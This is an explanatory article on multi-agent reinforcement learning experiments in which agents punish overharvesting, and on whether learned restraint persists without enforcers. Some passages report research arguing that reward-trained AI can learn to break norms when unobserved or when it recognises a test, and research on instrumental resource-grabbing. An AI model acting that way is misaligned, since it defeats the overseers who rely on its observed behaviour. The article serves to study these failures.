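# Multi-agent environments where other agents punish hoarding and resource grabbing

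## Sanctions in a shared-resource game, and what transfer would mean

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers use it partly to study how groups manage resources that anyone can overuse. In some of these environments, one agent can punish another by fining it, freezing it, or removing it from the game for a while. An agent that grabs too much may then lose more than it gains, and can learn to grab less. This doesn't show what the agent will do later, when no other agent can or will punish it, and testing that is harder than it looks.

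### The resource and the dilemma

A common-pool resource is hard to keep others from using and shrinks as each user takes from it. Fisheries, groundwater and grazing land are the usual examples. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, describe a renewable resource of this kind as a stock with a flow, like the fish in a lake and the new fish added each season. Users take from the flow, but its size depends on the stock, so taking a lot now leaves less for later. Each user keeps everything it takes but shares the later loss with everyone else. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by taking more, but all are worse off if everyone does.

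Suppose four agents share an orchard. An agent that picks one apple more than the orchard can sustain gains 1 apple now, but slower regrowth later leaves the group with 2 fewer apples, a loss of half an apple for each agent. The picker therefore gains half an apple overall, and the other three each lose half an apple. If all four each pick an extra apple, each gains 1 and loses 2. Restraint means leaving that apple on the tree although picking it would bring immediate reward. An agent that shows restraint alone still loses half an apple for every extra apple the others pick.

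A reinforcement-learning agent starts with none of this built in. It has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action given what the agent observes, and it receives a numerical reward after each step (here, 1 for each apple). Learning adjusts the policy to raise the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Learning is independent when each agent adjusts its own policy using only its own observations and rewards. The other agents are then part of its environment, and they keep changing because they are learning too.

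Discounting makes the dilemma worse. Perolat and colleagues' apple-harvesting game uses a default discount factor (γ) of 0.99, so a reward 69 steps away counts for half as much as an immediate one. If regrowth takes that long, the picker's own later loss shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.25, and its net gain from the extra apple rises from 0.5 to about 0.75.

### When a sanction makes restraint pay

A sanction is an act by which one agent lowers another's reward, or its chance of reward, in response to something the other agent did. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) formally defines punishment to include actions that make the recipient's future rewards less probable or delay them. Most of the environments use zapping, which some papers call tagging: an agent fires a beam that freezes, fines or temporarily removes whoever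 it hits. In Perolat and colleagues' game, a hit deducts no points but removes the target for 25 steps, so it misses the apples it would have picked. An enforcer is any agent or institution that is able and disposed to sanction, and an experimenter can take away either the ability or the disposition.

Let g be the net gain from taking, s the size of the sanction in the same units, and p the probability that the sanction follows. Compared with restraint, taking is worth g − ps on average, so restraint pays only when

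p × s > g.

In the orchard, g is 0.5. If a zap reduces its target's harvest by 2 apples, an agent does better by showing restraint when more than a quarter of such thefts lead to a zap.

The formula holds only if agents that hold back are never zapped, but they often are. In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, agents also have reason to zap each other to compete for food. If a restrained agent gets zapped with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q) × s > g. When zapping is indiscriminate, p and q are equal, so punishment can't teach restraint however severe it is, though it may well teach agents to keep away from each other.

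Doubling the penalty can make up for halving the chance of punishment, p, but if p falls to zero, no penalty can make up for it, and the agent again gains by taking whenever g is positive. Deterrence is restraint that depends on the expected penalty. Strictly, the p that governs behavior is the one the agent's policy has learned from past experience, which can lag well behind the real one.

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that training by reward can instill a norm only as a penalty of this sort, to be weighed against the gain from breaking it. Their argument is conceptual and concerns training AI models to comply with norms, but it fits the orchard closely. A large enough gain outweighs the penalty even when punishment is certain. And because only violations that somebody notices are penalized, training does not favor steady compliance over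 a conditional policy that breaks the norm whenever nobody will find out. If training also includes moments when an unnoticed violation brings more reward, the conditional policy earns more overall and learning favors it. Baum and colleagues do not claim that every trained model ends up conditional. In an orchard where enforcers watched every tree throughout training, the two policies would earn the same reward, and which one emerged would depend on the network, the exploration and chance. If the enforcers sometimes wandered off, learning would favor the conditional policy.

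A language model's behavior can depend strongly on whether punishment is possible. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on rewards shared by whole teams of its copies. They tested it at intervals in a public goods game, in which players choose how much of an endowment to contribute to the common good. With a punishment stage, contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout training. Without one, they peaked at 81% and then ranged from 31% to 53% over the later checkpoints. The model had not learned its generosity under sanctions, so the gap measures its response to the current rules and does not test transfer.

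The same team's fishing game is harder to interpret. Fishers asked for at most 6% more than the sustainable quota, the stock never collapsed, and nobody used the reporting authority. The lack of sanctions could mean that deterrence worked perfectly or that the group didn't need deterring.

### What a sanctioned agent may have learned

Transfer means that behavior learned where enforcers are present continues where they are absent. Internalized restraint is a stronger notion, because it requires the agent to hold back even when it expects no sanction and would gain by taking more. *How we learn social norms*, which proposes a three-stage model of how people learn norms, makes a similar distinction. It treats a norm as internalized when someone follows it from their own motive rather than because of surveillance or sanction.

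An agent that trained among enforcers and now leaves the extra apple alone may have learned only to avoid sanctions, with the sight of an enforcer as its cue. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), a paper on agents that infer norms from what others do, points out that a sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply. An agent with no aversion to violations themselves can know the norm and still follow it only because it expects punishment. Animal experiments give some reason to expect this outcome. According to the review *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment*, animals that learned to seek a reward in one setting and were then punished for it in another resume seeking it back in the original setting.

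The agent's restraint may instead be a habit, meaning that it no longer depends on the payoff. Psychologists detect habits with a devaluation test. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, experimenters gave mice 45 minutes with the flavored drink they had been earning by pressing a lever, then counted how often they pressed when pressing delivered nothing. Mice with limited training pressed less than they did after the same time with another flavor, which suggests they had been pressing to get the drink. A mouse acting from habit would have kept pressing. The equivalent test for a sanctioned agent is to remove the sanction and see whether the restraint stops. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed actions look like habits when the devaluation is too weak. Removing enforcers without the agent noticing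 is a weak devaluation, so restraint that continues afterward may not be a habit.

Finally, the agent may have acquired a preference for leaving the resource. In people, according to *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology*, internalized norms become goals in themselves and motivate action regardless of other payoffs and sanctions, though they make behavior somewhat less flexible. What this would mean for an artificial agent is less obvious, because its designers set its reward. They can add a pseudoreward for restraint, which is an extra reward used in training that is not part of the game's score. Or the trained policy can act as though the reward included such a term. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use the term "behavioral objective" for the reward that an agent appears to pursue competently, whether or not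 it was trained on that reward.

These possibilities come apart once the enforcers are gone. "Frozen" in the table means that the designers have stopped updating the agent's network.

| What the agent learned | Enforcers visibly gone, weights frozen | Enforcers gone, learning continues |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid sanctions | Takes at once, if training taught it to tell when enforcers are away | Taking spreads quickly |
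| A habit of restraint | Holds back however large the gain, even where restraint serves no purpose | Restraint wears away as the agent happens to take and nothing follows |
| A preference for leaving the resource | Holds back up to some price, then gives way | Restraint wears away too, unless the reward itself contains a term for it |

Continued learning is the less informative test, because ordinary reinforcement learning should erode any restraint that the reward does not support. Perolat and colleagues' agents still took a random action on one step in ten at the end of their exploration schedule, so each of the eight actions came up at least once in about 80 steps on average. An agent that explores at this rate will eventually take the forbidden apple, not get zapped, and learn from the reward. How quickly its restraint fades may still be some evidence of what the restraint was based on.

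Frozen weights do not guarantee fixed behavior either. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) used agents with a memory network, which lets them adapt to unfamiliar situations within an episode. If such an agent had learned only to avoid sanctions, it might begin cautiously, take one apple, see that no sanction follows and take the rest. An average over the whole episode would obscure this change, so the first and last minutes should be measured separately.

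Mao and colleagues also use behavior to probe motives. In their game, a tall agent could reach fruit for a short one, and they made helping harder by widening a barren strip that the tall agent had to cross. Agents whose reward included regard for others were less sensitive to the added difficulty than more self-interested ones. An agent that ignores all difficulty would also pass this test, so Mao and colleagues require that it still respond to difficulty in morally neutral behavior. Their agents differed only in how they responded to the difficulty of helping.

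In the orchard, the method would raise the value of the extra apple, with no enforcer present, until the agent took it. A narrow habit, confined to apples, could still pass both of Mao and colleagues' checks. One way to expose it would be to let the apples regrow no matter how many the agents pick. An agent that favored a healthy stock would then have no reason to hold back, but an agent acting from habit would still do so. An agent that preferred unpicked apples as such would be very hard to tell from one with a habit, except that it should pick an apple if the apple is worth enough.

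### Four ways of taking the enforcers away

The predictions also depend on how an experimenter removes the enforcers. The simplest way is to disable the punishing action. The agent's neighbors would still look the same, so an agent that had only learned to avoid sanctions would keep holding back for a while, and this could be mistaken for restraint that doesn't depend on sanctions. Disabling zapping also affects the stock, because it leaves more agents in play to harvest. Perolat and colleagues ran their game without the beam, but with agents that had learned without it from the start. Those agents depleted the apples more often. This shows that the beam changed what agents learned, but not whether anything they learned would persist once it was removed.

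Experimenters can instead add co-players who never punish. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a suite of multi-agent tests, includes "pacifist" bots that were trained with a penalty for zapping. The agents under test meet these bots without retraining. Unless those agents can recognize a pacifist, they have no more warning that punishment is gone than when the beam is disabled. The bots also overharvest. When a neighbor is about to strip a tree, leaving the last apple saves nothing, so an agent that takes it may be responding sensibly to the neighbor rather than to the lack of punishment.

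Testing an agent alone removes the dilemma as well as the enforcers. A lone agent in the orchard that gains 1 apple by overharvesting bears the whole later loss of 2, so restraint is in its interest even without sanctions. Perolat and colleagues found that single agents learn to harvest sustainably, and Agapiou and colleagues note that a single agent has no incentive to take the last apple in a patch except near the end of the episode. Restraint when alone is therefore almost no evidence of internalization. The closing steps might still be a useful test, because regrowth no longer matters then and even a lone agent gives up reward by sparing the last apple.

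The remaining option is to hide from the agent whether enforcers are present. Its learned estimate of p then stays above zero even when there are none, and deterrence alone predicts that it will hold back as long as that estimate times s exceeds g. Hidden enforcement may restrain agents well, but we can't tell from that restraint whether an agent is avoiding a zap or would behave the same without the threat. Baum and colleagues raise the reverse problem for AI models, which may comply when they seem unobserved because they have recognized the test.

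In a clean test, the enforcers would be plainly absent, and training would have given the agent a chance to learn to recognize their absence. Neighbors would harvest at the same pace as before, taking would bring the agent a real gain, and its weights would be frozen.

### Apples and territory

In the orchard, the apples are themselves the reward, whereas other resources matter only for what they help an agent get. When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to just one agent out of twelve, that agent drove the others out of a small territory, harvested sustainably inside it and collected more apples than they did. The land gave no reward itself, but it was a means to getting apples, as tools or influence over other agents can be.

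Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, worry more about an agent seeking land, a means of getting apples, than about it seeking the apples themselves. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) summarizes the standard view, which it traces to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom among others, that certain intermediate aims tend to be useful to a sufficiently capable agent across a wide range of final goals. Gathering resources is a common example. An agent that holds land only for its apples should give it up when it stops yielding any. But if more land always meant more reward in training, nothing in the agent's experience separates land from reward, and it may keep seeking land after it stops being useful.

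Trained agents in simple environments have kept collecting resources that were no longer useful. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where keys open chests and only opened chests bring reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was worth having. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agents routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys opened nothing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) models the mistaken goal as a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, with η between 0 and 1. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, learned to collect protective shields. In longer episodes they kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters, and so collected fewer of the apples that earned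 them reward.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a reward function that slightly confuses means with ends can do a lot of damage. The paper studies errors in the reward function itself, including one that designers infer from human choices, rather than errors in what an agent learns from a correct reward function. In its example, a common state is worth 0, a stepping stone is worth −1 and a goal is worth a large number M. After reaching the goal, the agent spends a long time back in the common state. If the reward function wrongly assigns M/20 to the stepping stone, the best policy under that function is to stay there forever. The agent's true reward is then −1 at every step, the worst possible average.

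Sanctions are one way to keep a means, such as holding land, from always serving its end, such as gathering apples. If neighbors zap an agent that fences off too much land, more land sometimes brings fewer apples, and a policy that seeks land for its own sake scores worse than one that keeps track of apples. Langosco and colleagues saw a comparable effect from varied training levels. In the game CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end learned to run right and ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this problem. That experiment involved no sanctions, so extending its lesson to punished land-grabbing is an inference.

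The deterrence condition limits the inference, because sanctions break the link between land and reward only where they are applied. An agent could correctly learn that land is worth having wherever nobody punishes. Enforcement can also make new abilities valuable, such as evading or removing enforcers. In Perolat and colleagues' game, the only armed agent took its land with the same beam that could have been used to punish land-grabbing.

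## The commons game in which agents can remove each other

Much of the later work on sanctions and shared resources uses some version of the apple game that Perolat and colleagues introduced in 2017. They studied how independent, self-interested learners would use a common-pool resource without being told how to share it. Their agents first depleted the apples, then learned to zap each other, and the apples recovered. Most of the evidence suggests that the apples recovered for some reason other than agents learning restraint from punishment.

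### The rules and the last apple

The game takes place on a grid. An agent sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to each side. At each step it can move, turn, stand still or fire the beam. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the apples return to their starting positions. Within an episode, a picked apple can grow back in the same place, with a probability that depends on how many apples remain nearby.

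| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth at each step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 |

The beam removes its target for 25 steps, and the shooter loses some harvesting time while chasing and aiming. In the experiments with people that inspired the game, participants could instead pay a fee to fine each other.

In an isolated patch of five trees arranged in a plus sign, each tree is within two squares of the other four. A single remaining apple lets the patch produce 0.04 apples per step on average, because each of the four bare trees has a 0.01 chance of regrowth. The patch produces 0.03 apples per step with two apples left, 0.1 with three and 0.05 with four. The best policy is to keep three apples on the trees and pick only the surplus, which yields about one apple every 10 steps.

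Suppose one apple remains in a patch and the episode has 500 steps to go. An agent that eats it gains 1 apple, and the patch stays bare. If every agent leaves it, the second apple takes about 25 steps to appear and the third another 34. The patch then yields 0.1 apples per step for the remaining 441 steps, so eating the last apple deprives the group of about 44 apples.

Discounting makes the loss much smaller from the agents' point of view. At the game's discount factor of 0.99, those 44 later apples are worth about 5.8 apples now. An agent alone on the patch should still spare the last apple, since 5.8 is more than 1. If twelve agents split the later harvest equally, each share is worth only 0.48, so an agent does better by eating the apple even when the other eleven are sure to hold back. Sparing the apple is still better with five agents, whose shares are worth 1.16 each, but not with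 six, whose shares are worth 0.97.

The beam can change this calculation, but how much the target loses depends on where it stands. An agent that picks one apple every 10 steps loses about 2.5 apples during a 25-step absence. Among twelve agents, eating the last apple brings a net gain of 0.52, so removal would deter it if eating raised the chance of a zap by more than 21 percentage points. But an agent among bare trees loses nothing when it is removed. Removal is therefore a weak sanction where apples are most depleted, whereas a fine takes the same amount everywhere.

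### Four measures of how a group is doing

Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures of the whole group because an agent's own score is a poor indicator of the state of the orchard. In the table, N is the number of agents, T is the number of steps in an episode, and Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Total reward per step: (R₁ + … + R_N) / T | 1,200 apples in 1,000 steps gives 1.2 |
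| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient: 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ\|Rᵢ − Rⱼ\| / (2N ΣᵢRᵢ) | 1 if all twelve agents collect the same, 1/12 if one collects everything |
| Sustainability | The average step at which agents collect their rewards | About 500 for a steady harvest, 250 if the apples run out halfway |
| Peace | The average number of agents in play | 12 if nobody gets hit, 9 if each agent spends a quarter of its time out |

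None of these metrics measures restraint. Sustainability comes closest, but it records only when agents collect apples. A group can score well because its members spare the last apples, because a few agents guard most of the trees, or because half the group is out of the game.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, later devised a measure of individual restraint for a similar game. They call the last unpicked apple in a patch "endangered" and give each agent an abstention score. An agent that eats no endangered apples scores 1, and the score falls as it eats more of them or eats them earlier. Perolat and colleagues did not collect a score like this. Measured before and after agents learned to zap, it would have shown whether individual agents had become more restrained.

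### Plenty, collapse and recovery

On a large open map, the group went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, tragedy and maturity. Naivety lasted for about 900 episodes. The agents began by moving at random and picking whatever apples they reached. This left the stock healthy, and the group's efficiency was close to the highest it would reach. The agents gradually learned to head for dense clusters of apples. They found no benefit in zapping and soon gave it up, so peace rose.

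The tragedy began once the agents became good at harvesting. Every agent picked as fast as it could, so the apples had no time to regrow and sustainability fell sharply. At the low point, the agents collected fewer than half as many apples per episode as they had when they moved at random. In a recording from episode 1,100, the orchard is bare after about 500 steps.

Agents may exhaust the apples even when they understand the problem. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested recent language models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in teams of five copies, on a variant of the game with hidden reward and regrowth rules. The strongest model discussed the dilemma in its notes, but every team eventually ran out of apples.

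The third phase began around episode 1,500. When apples were very scarce, agents learned that zapping a rival left more for themselves. They then gradually learned to zap when apples were more plentiful. Peace declined steadily while efficiency and sustainability rose, eventually slightly exceeding their original levels. In a recording from episode 3,900, apples remain on the trees throughout the episode.

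The agents that Perolat and colleagues trained without the beam ended with considerably lower sustainability. That comparison doesn't show whether the beam helped through the threat of removal or through the removals themselves, because disabling it eliminates both.

### Why the apples came back

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to fewer agents harvesting at once. If each of twelve agents gets hit ten times in an episode, each spends 250 of its 1,000 steps out of the game, and on average only nine are harvesting. The remaining agents can pick as greedily as before and still do less damage as a group, so this explanation doesn't require any agent to have learned to leave apples unpicked.

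A smaller population could also produce some genuine restraint, though not through fear of punishment. In the five-tree patch, an agent that expects to share the later harvest with only three or four others does better by leaving the last apple unpicked. If zapping keeps most rivals away for long enough, the agents that zap have a reason to conserve the patch they control.

Deterrence could also have contributed. An agent that learns that crowded patches are dangerous may stay away from them, which helps the apples regrow. But agents can't learn restraint from indiscriminate zapping, and they had no reason to target overharvesters, since removing a careful neighbor frees up as many apples as removing an equally fast but careless one. Perolat and colleagues do not report whether the zapped agents had been overharvesting. Removing agents at random, at the rate at which the trained agents zapped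 each other, would have been a useful control. If the apples recovered just as well, deterrence would not be needed to explain the recovery.

One of the paper's reviewers for NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference, asked for a comparison with direct penalties instead of lost harvesting time. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) ran a similar experiment in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. A hit takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the shooter, and no agent is removed from play. Groups of five ordinary self-interested agents failed to harvest sustainably. McKee and colleagues used the same penalties and found that selfish agents at first penalized each other so often that their returns were negative. The agents then learned to stop, which improved their scores, but they never reliably avoided depleting the apples.

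These results fit the population explanation well. A fine doesn't remove a competitor, so a selfish agent that fines another loses 1 point for a benefit that goes mostly to the group, and it soon stops fining others. The evidence is still indirect, because Hughes and colleagues also changed the group size, the regrowth probabilities and the learning algorithm.

Fines can protect the orchard if somebody has a motive to keep imposing them. Hughes and colleagues gave some agents an additional penalty for falling behind the others, equal to

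5 × (sum of the amounts by which others are ahead) / (N − 1),

where the amounts come from a running total of recent rewards. In a group of five, an agent that is 2 points behind each of the others loses 10. Fining the agents that are ahead closes the gap. One such agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, though the group lost a huge part of its reward to fines. When the experimenters delayed the penalty, so that it no longer coincided with the overharvesting, the benefit disappeared.

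No agent leaves this version of the game, so the other agents must have changed their behavior; a smaller population can't explain the improvement. This is better evidence of deterrence than anything in the removal game, although the agents may have learned to avoid the enforcer rather than to spare apples. Hughes and colleagues note that avoiding the enforcer may itself be cooperative in this game. They did not test how the other agents would behave without the enforcer after training.

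The recovery may depend on details of the set-up. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) trained ten agents for 10,000 episodes in a reimplementation of the game that included the removal beam. Without any additional mechanism, their average return peaked at about 67 apples and then declined to about 50. Sustainability fell from about 480 to 260, roughly the value for a harvest that ends halfway through the episode. These averages over ten runs show no recovery, although training lasted several times longer than Perolat and colleagues' agents needed to begin recovering. Wu's agents saw only five squares in each direction, which may have made it harder to hunt rivals or guard territory, but nobody has tested whether this explains the lack of recovery.

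Wu then added reputations. Agents lost standing for eating one of the last two apples in another agent's view, for being seen where no apples were left, and for zapping an agent in good standing. They gained standing for passing up an endangered apple. Average returns rose above 110, and sustainability and peace were both higher than in the groups without reputations. In the original game, by contrast, sustainability had risen as peace fell. With reputations, there were more apples even though more agents were in play, which is consistent with restraint and can't be explained by population loss.

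But Wu also gave each agent a pseudoreward at every step equal to its current reputation, which ranged from −1 to 1. Over 1,000 steps, a perfect reputation would be worth up to 1,000 points, about nine times the harvest. The agents therefore had a strong reason to spare apples even if nobody ever fired the beam. The experiment shows that such a reward produces sustainable harvesting, but it provides little evidence about what agents learn from removal without that reward.

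### Zapping as a way to take land

The clearest example of how a selfish agent uses the beam comes from Perolat and colleagues' group of twelve, in which only one agent was armed. That agent took a territory and generally kept a healthy stock there, as the earlier arithmetic predicts for an agent that doesn't have to share.

The unarmed agents stripped the rest of the map, which was most of it. They had trained under the threat of removal throughout and learned to stay out of one area, but they were no more careful elsewhere. This is only weak evidence about whether restraint learned through punishment transfers to other situations, because the armed agent punished trespassing but not overharvesting outside its territory. It does show that an enforcer can protect one patch of apples without teaching the other agents to conserve them.

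Walls make it easier for agents to exclude each other, even when every agent can remove others. Perolat and colleagues compared maps with the same number and arrangement of apples but different barriers. Each walled region had one entrance on the first map and three on the second, and the third map had no interior walls. Inequality was higher where agents could exclude each other more easily. On the single-entrance map, the first agent that learned to guard a region took most of the rewards for a long time before the others caught up. In a variant where one region had denser, faster-growing apples, the others never caught up. On the other two maps, learning first gave no lasting advantage. Later versions of the game also have walled regions, including one in *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), where agents guard single-entrance rooms by zapping intruders.

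Groups can also divide a resource without excluding anyone. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, let up to 64 simulated fishers observe a shared but meaningless signal, such as the date. The fishers learned to use it to coordinate when to harvest, which raised their total welfare by 258% on average. Danassis and colleagues report that fairness stayed high, and contrast this with the inequality that territories can bring.

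To work out what incentives the beam creates, Perolat and colleagues treated each agent's whole policy as a single choice between zapping and not zapping. They simulated groups with different numbers of each type and plotted the average returns in a Schelling diagram. After 3,000 episodes of training, zappers earned more than non-zappers in every mixture. Zapping was therefore the better choice whatever the others did, and the only equilibrium had all twelve agents zapping. Yet the group's average return was highest with seven non-zappers and five zappers (the NIPS reviewer read the peak as six non-zappers). A group with a few zappers does better than one with none, but self-interest leads to far more zapping than is best for the group.

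After 500 episodes of training, an agent that switched from zapping to not zapping lowered every other agent's returns. By 3,000 episodes, when there were more than five non-zappers, the same switch helped the remaining zappers and hurt the other non-zappers. A plausible reason is that the zappers then had one fewer rival that could zap them, while the non-zappers had one more competitor on the land they could still reach. If so, zappers benefit from disarming others, which is an odd incentive for agents that might enforce a common rule.

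*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier game with no overharvesting to punish. Two agents collected apples that grew back after a fixed delay, however many the agents took. Two hits with the beam removed a rival for a set period, and the only reason to fire was to get the rival's share of the apples. The agents learned to fire more when apples were scarce and when removal lasted longer. Leibo and colleagues counted frequent use of the beam as defection, the selfish choice in a social dilemma.

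A longer removal should be a stronger deterrent because the target loses more time to collect apples, but it also gives the shooter more time alone with them. More severe punishment therefore makes aggression more rewarding. A fine avoids this problem if no agent receives the proceeds, but as the experiments with fines showed, selfish agents then have no reason to impose it.

Some researchers now classify a zap by its target. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) counts it as defection to eat the last apples or to zap an agent that has not defected. Wu's reputation rules make a similar distinction. Among the groups Wu compared, the one without reputations aimed the smallest share of its zaps at agents with a negative reputation score, as one would expect if agents use the beam mainly to compete.

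### Restraint without rivals

A lone agent doesn't need others to stop it from overharvesting, because any apples that fail to regrow are its own loss. Perolat and colleagues trained a single agent on a small map where an agent moving at random would sometimes eat every apple. The trained agent learned a route close to the best possible one, which kept the apples growing.

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained one agent in a later version of the game, then added others one at a time while all of them kept learning. The lone agent collected more than any larger group did in total. With two to four agents, harvests stayed good in all five runs. With five to seven, harvests collapsed because each agent bore too little of the loss from overharvesting. The group size at which harvests collapsed is close to the one calculated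 for the five-tree patch, but this is partly coincidence, since the patches and regrowth rules differ.

In another experiment, Willis and colleagues put together seven agents that had each trained alone. These agents had learned how the apples regrew, but they still did not settle into sustainable harvesting unless they had to share their rewards. Agents that had already learned to overharvest together recovered once each kept only 29% of its own reward and split the rest equally among the others. Even then, the seven collected less in total than one agent could alone. Willis and colleagues point out that, with rewards fully shared, all seven would have done better if one had harvested while the other six stayed idle in an empty corner. This is the most extreme form of the population explanation, and it does not involve zapping.

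On the large open map, a healthy stock of apples would be even weaker evidence of a lone agent's restraint, because Perolat and colleagues designed the map so that one agent could not strip it, even by picking as fast as it could.

Testing a formerly punished agent alone could still be informative if it were compared with an agent trained alone. In the five-tree patch, a self-interested agent working alone should keep about three apples on the trees. If the formerly punished agent did the same, self-interest would be enough to explain its behavior. If it kept four or five, it would be giving up reward to leave apples unpicked, which might reflect a habit or a preference. If it stripped the patch with plenty of time left, it would be reducing only its own future reward, and one could fairly conclude that punishment had not taught it to value the stock.

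## Taboo berries and paid punishers

Agents in the apple game had no particular reason to aim the beam at overharvesters. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) uses a foraging game in which zapping earns a reward only if the target has broken a rule. The researchers also froze the trained agents' networks and tested each agent alone. This is one of the few direct checks on whether restraint learned under punishment continues when nobody can punish. The agents still held back, but their training could not have taught them that being alone was safe.

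### The rules of the game

Eight agents, drawn from a population of twelve, forage for 1,000 steps in a world of 33 by 12 squares. Berries come in 24 colors and are worth 4 points each. They grow back so quickly that agents don't compete for them and can't overharvest them, which means they are not a common-pool resource. Restraint in this environment means passing up berries of a particular color.

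Pink berries also give 4 points, but they are poisonous. The poison takes effect 100 steps later, and from then on every berry the agent eats gives only 1 point. If an agent eats a berry every 10 steps and most of the episode remains, eating a pink berry reduces its later reward by about 11 points, after discounting at the game's factor of 0.99.

An agent therefore benefits from avoiding pink berries, but this is hard to learn. By the time the poison takes effect, the agent has eaten many other berries, and it cannot see that it is poisoned. The training method probably made the problem worse, because the networks learned from sequences of 100 steps, which were too short to contain both a pink berry and its first ill effects.

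Every agent can zap others with a beam. The shooter loses 20 points for each hit, and the target loses 35. In two of the three versions of the game, eating a taboo berry also marks the eater, changing its color in the other agents' view but not in its own. An agent that zaps a marked target receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15 after the 20-point loss, and the zap clears the mark.

| Version | Taboo berries | Shooter's net payoff, marked target | Shooter's net payoff, unmarked target |
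|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | Agents never become marked | −20 |
| Poison taboo | Pink | +15 | −20 |
| Poison taboo plus harmless taboo | Pink and one harmless color | +15 | −20 |

Each zap lowers the group's total score by 20 points if the target is marked and by 55 if it isn't. A shooter who is unsure of the target's status gains on average only if the probability that the target is marked is above 20/35, or about 57%, which gives agents a reason to aim carefully.

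### When a taboo berry is worth eating

If p is the chance that eating a harmless taboo berry leads to a zap, the berry is worth

4 − 35p

points on average. This is positive only if p is below 4/35, or about 11%. An agent that expects other agents to catch one violation in ten should eat the berry, and one that expects them to catch one in eight should leave it.

The 11% figure assumes the agent would otherwise eat nothing. When an ordinary berry grows nearby, the agent loses only a few steps by passing up the taboo one, so a smaller risk of being zapped is enough to deter it. But if the zap comes 20 steps after the agent eats the berry, discounting reduces the fine to about 29 points and raises the threshold to 14%.

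The marking rule also has a loophole. An agent is either marked or not, so a marked agent that eats more taboo berries risks no additional penalty. Eating nine of them earns 36 points, more than the agent loses from the single zap that clears the mark. An agent can't see its own mark, but its network has a memory, so it could in principle learn to keep eating after a first violation.

### Punishment first, compliance later

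Köster and colleagues trained 15 separate populations in each version with a taboo and five in the version without one. The populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison, and the time they spent poisoned did not fall over training. With a taboo on pink berries, agents were penalized soon after eating them rather than losing reward 100 steps later, and the time spent poisoned quickly dropped. After the early stage of learning, groups with a taboo also collected more reward than groups without one, even after subtracting the reward lost to zapping.

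The agents first learned to stop zapping unmarked neighbors. They learned this fastest in the version without rules, where zapping never earns a reward. In the other two versions they had to learn to tell marked from unmarked targets, so mistaken zaps took longer to disappear. Zaps of marked agents then rose steeply and later declined. The agents were eating fewer taboo berries by then, so the decline reflected fewer violations to punish rather than failing enforcement.

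The 11% threshold helps explain this order. While enforcers are still unskilled and catch fewer than one violator in nine, an agent benefits from eating harmless taboo berries, so it has a reason to comply only after the group has become good at punishing.

A second taboo, against a harmless berry, can speed up this process. An enforcer has to notice a marked agent, chase it and hit it in the same way whichever berry the target ate. Complying is specific to each rule, because an agent must learn which colors to avoid. The extra taboo gives enforcers more violations to practice on, and the skill they gain also helps them enforce the rule against poison.

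Early in training, groups with two taboos ate more taboo berries and punished more often than groups with one taboo. Later they spent less time poisoned. They also ate fewer taboo berries in total, even though twice as many kinds were taboo.

Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared the groups' total rewards in each. Groups with the extra taboo earned significantly more in the fourth period (t(28) = 3.94, p = 0.0005), the fifth (t(28) = 3.26, p = 0.003) and the sixth (t(28) = 2.43, p = 0.022). Only the differences in the fourth and fifth periods remain significant after correcting for the ten comparisons.

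The advantage in total reward was temporary, although the extra taboo kept reducing poisoning. An earlier manuscript of the study, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), suggests that the advantage did not last because upholding a rule with no material use keeps reducing reward, and because agents may have avoided poison by crude means, such as moving more slowly in general.

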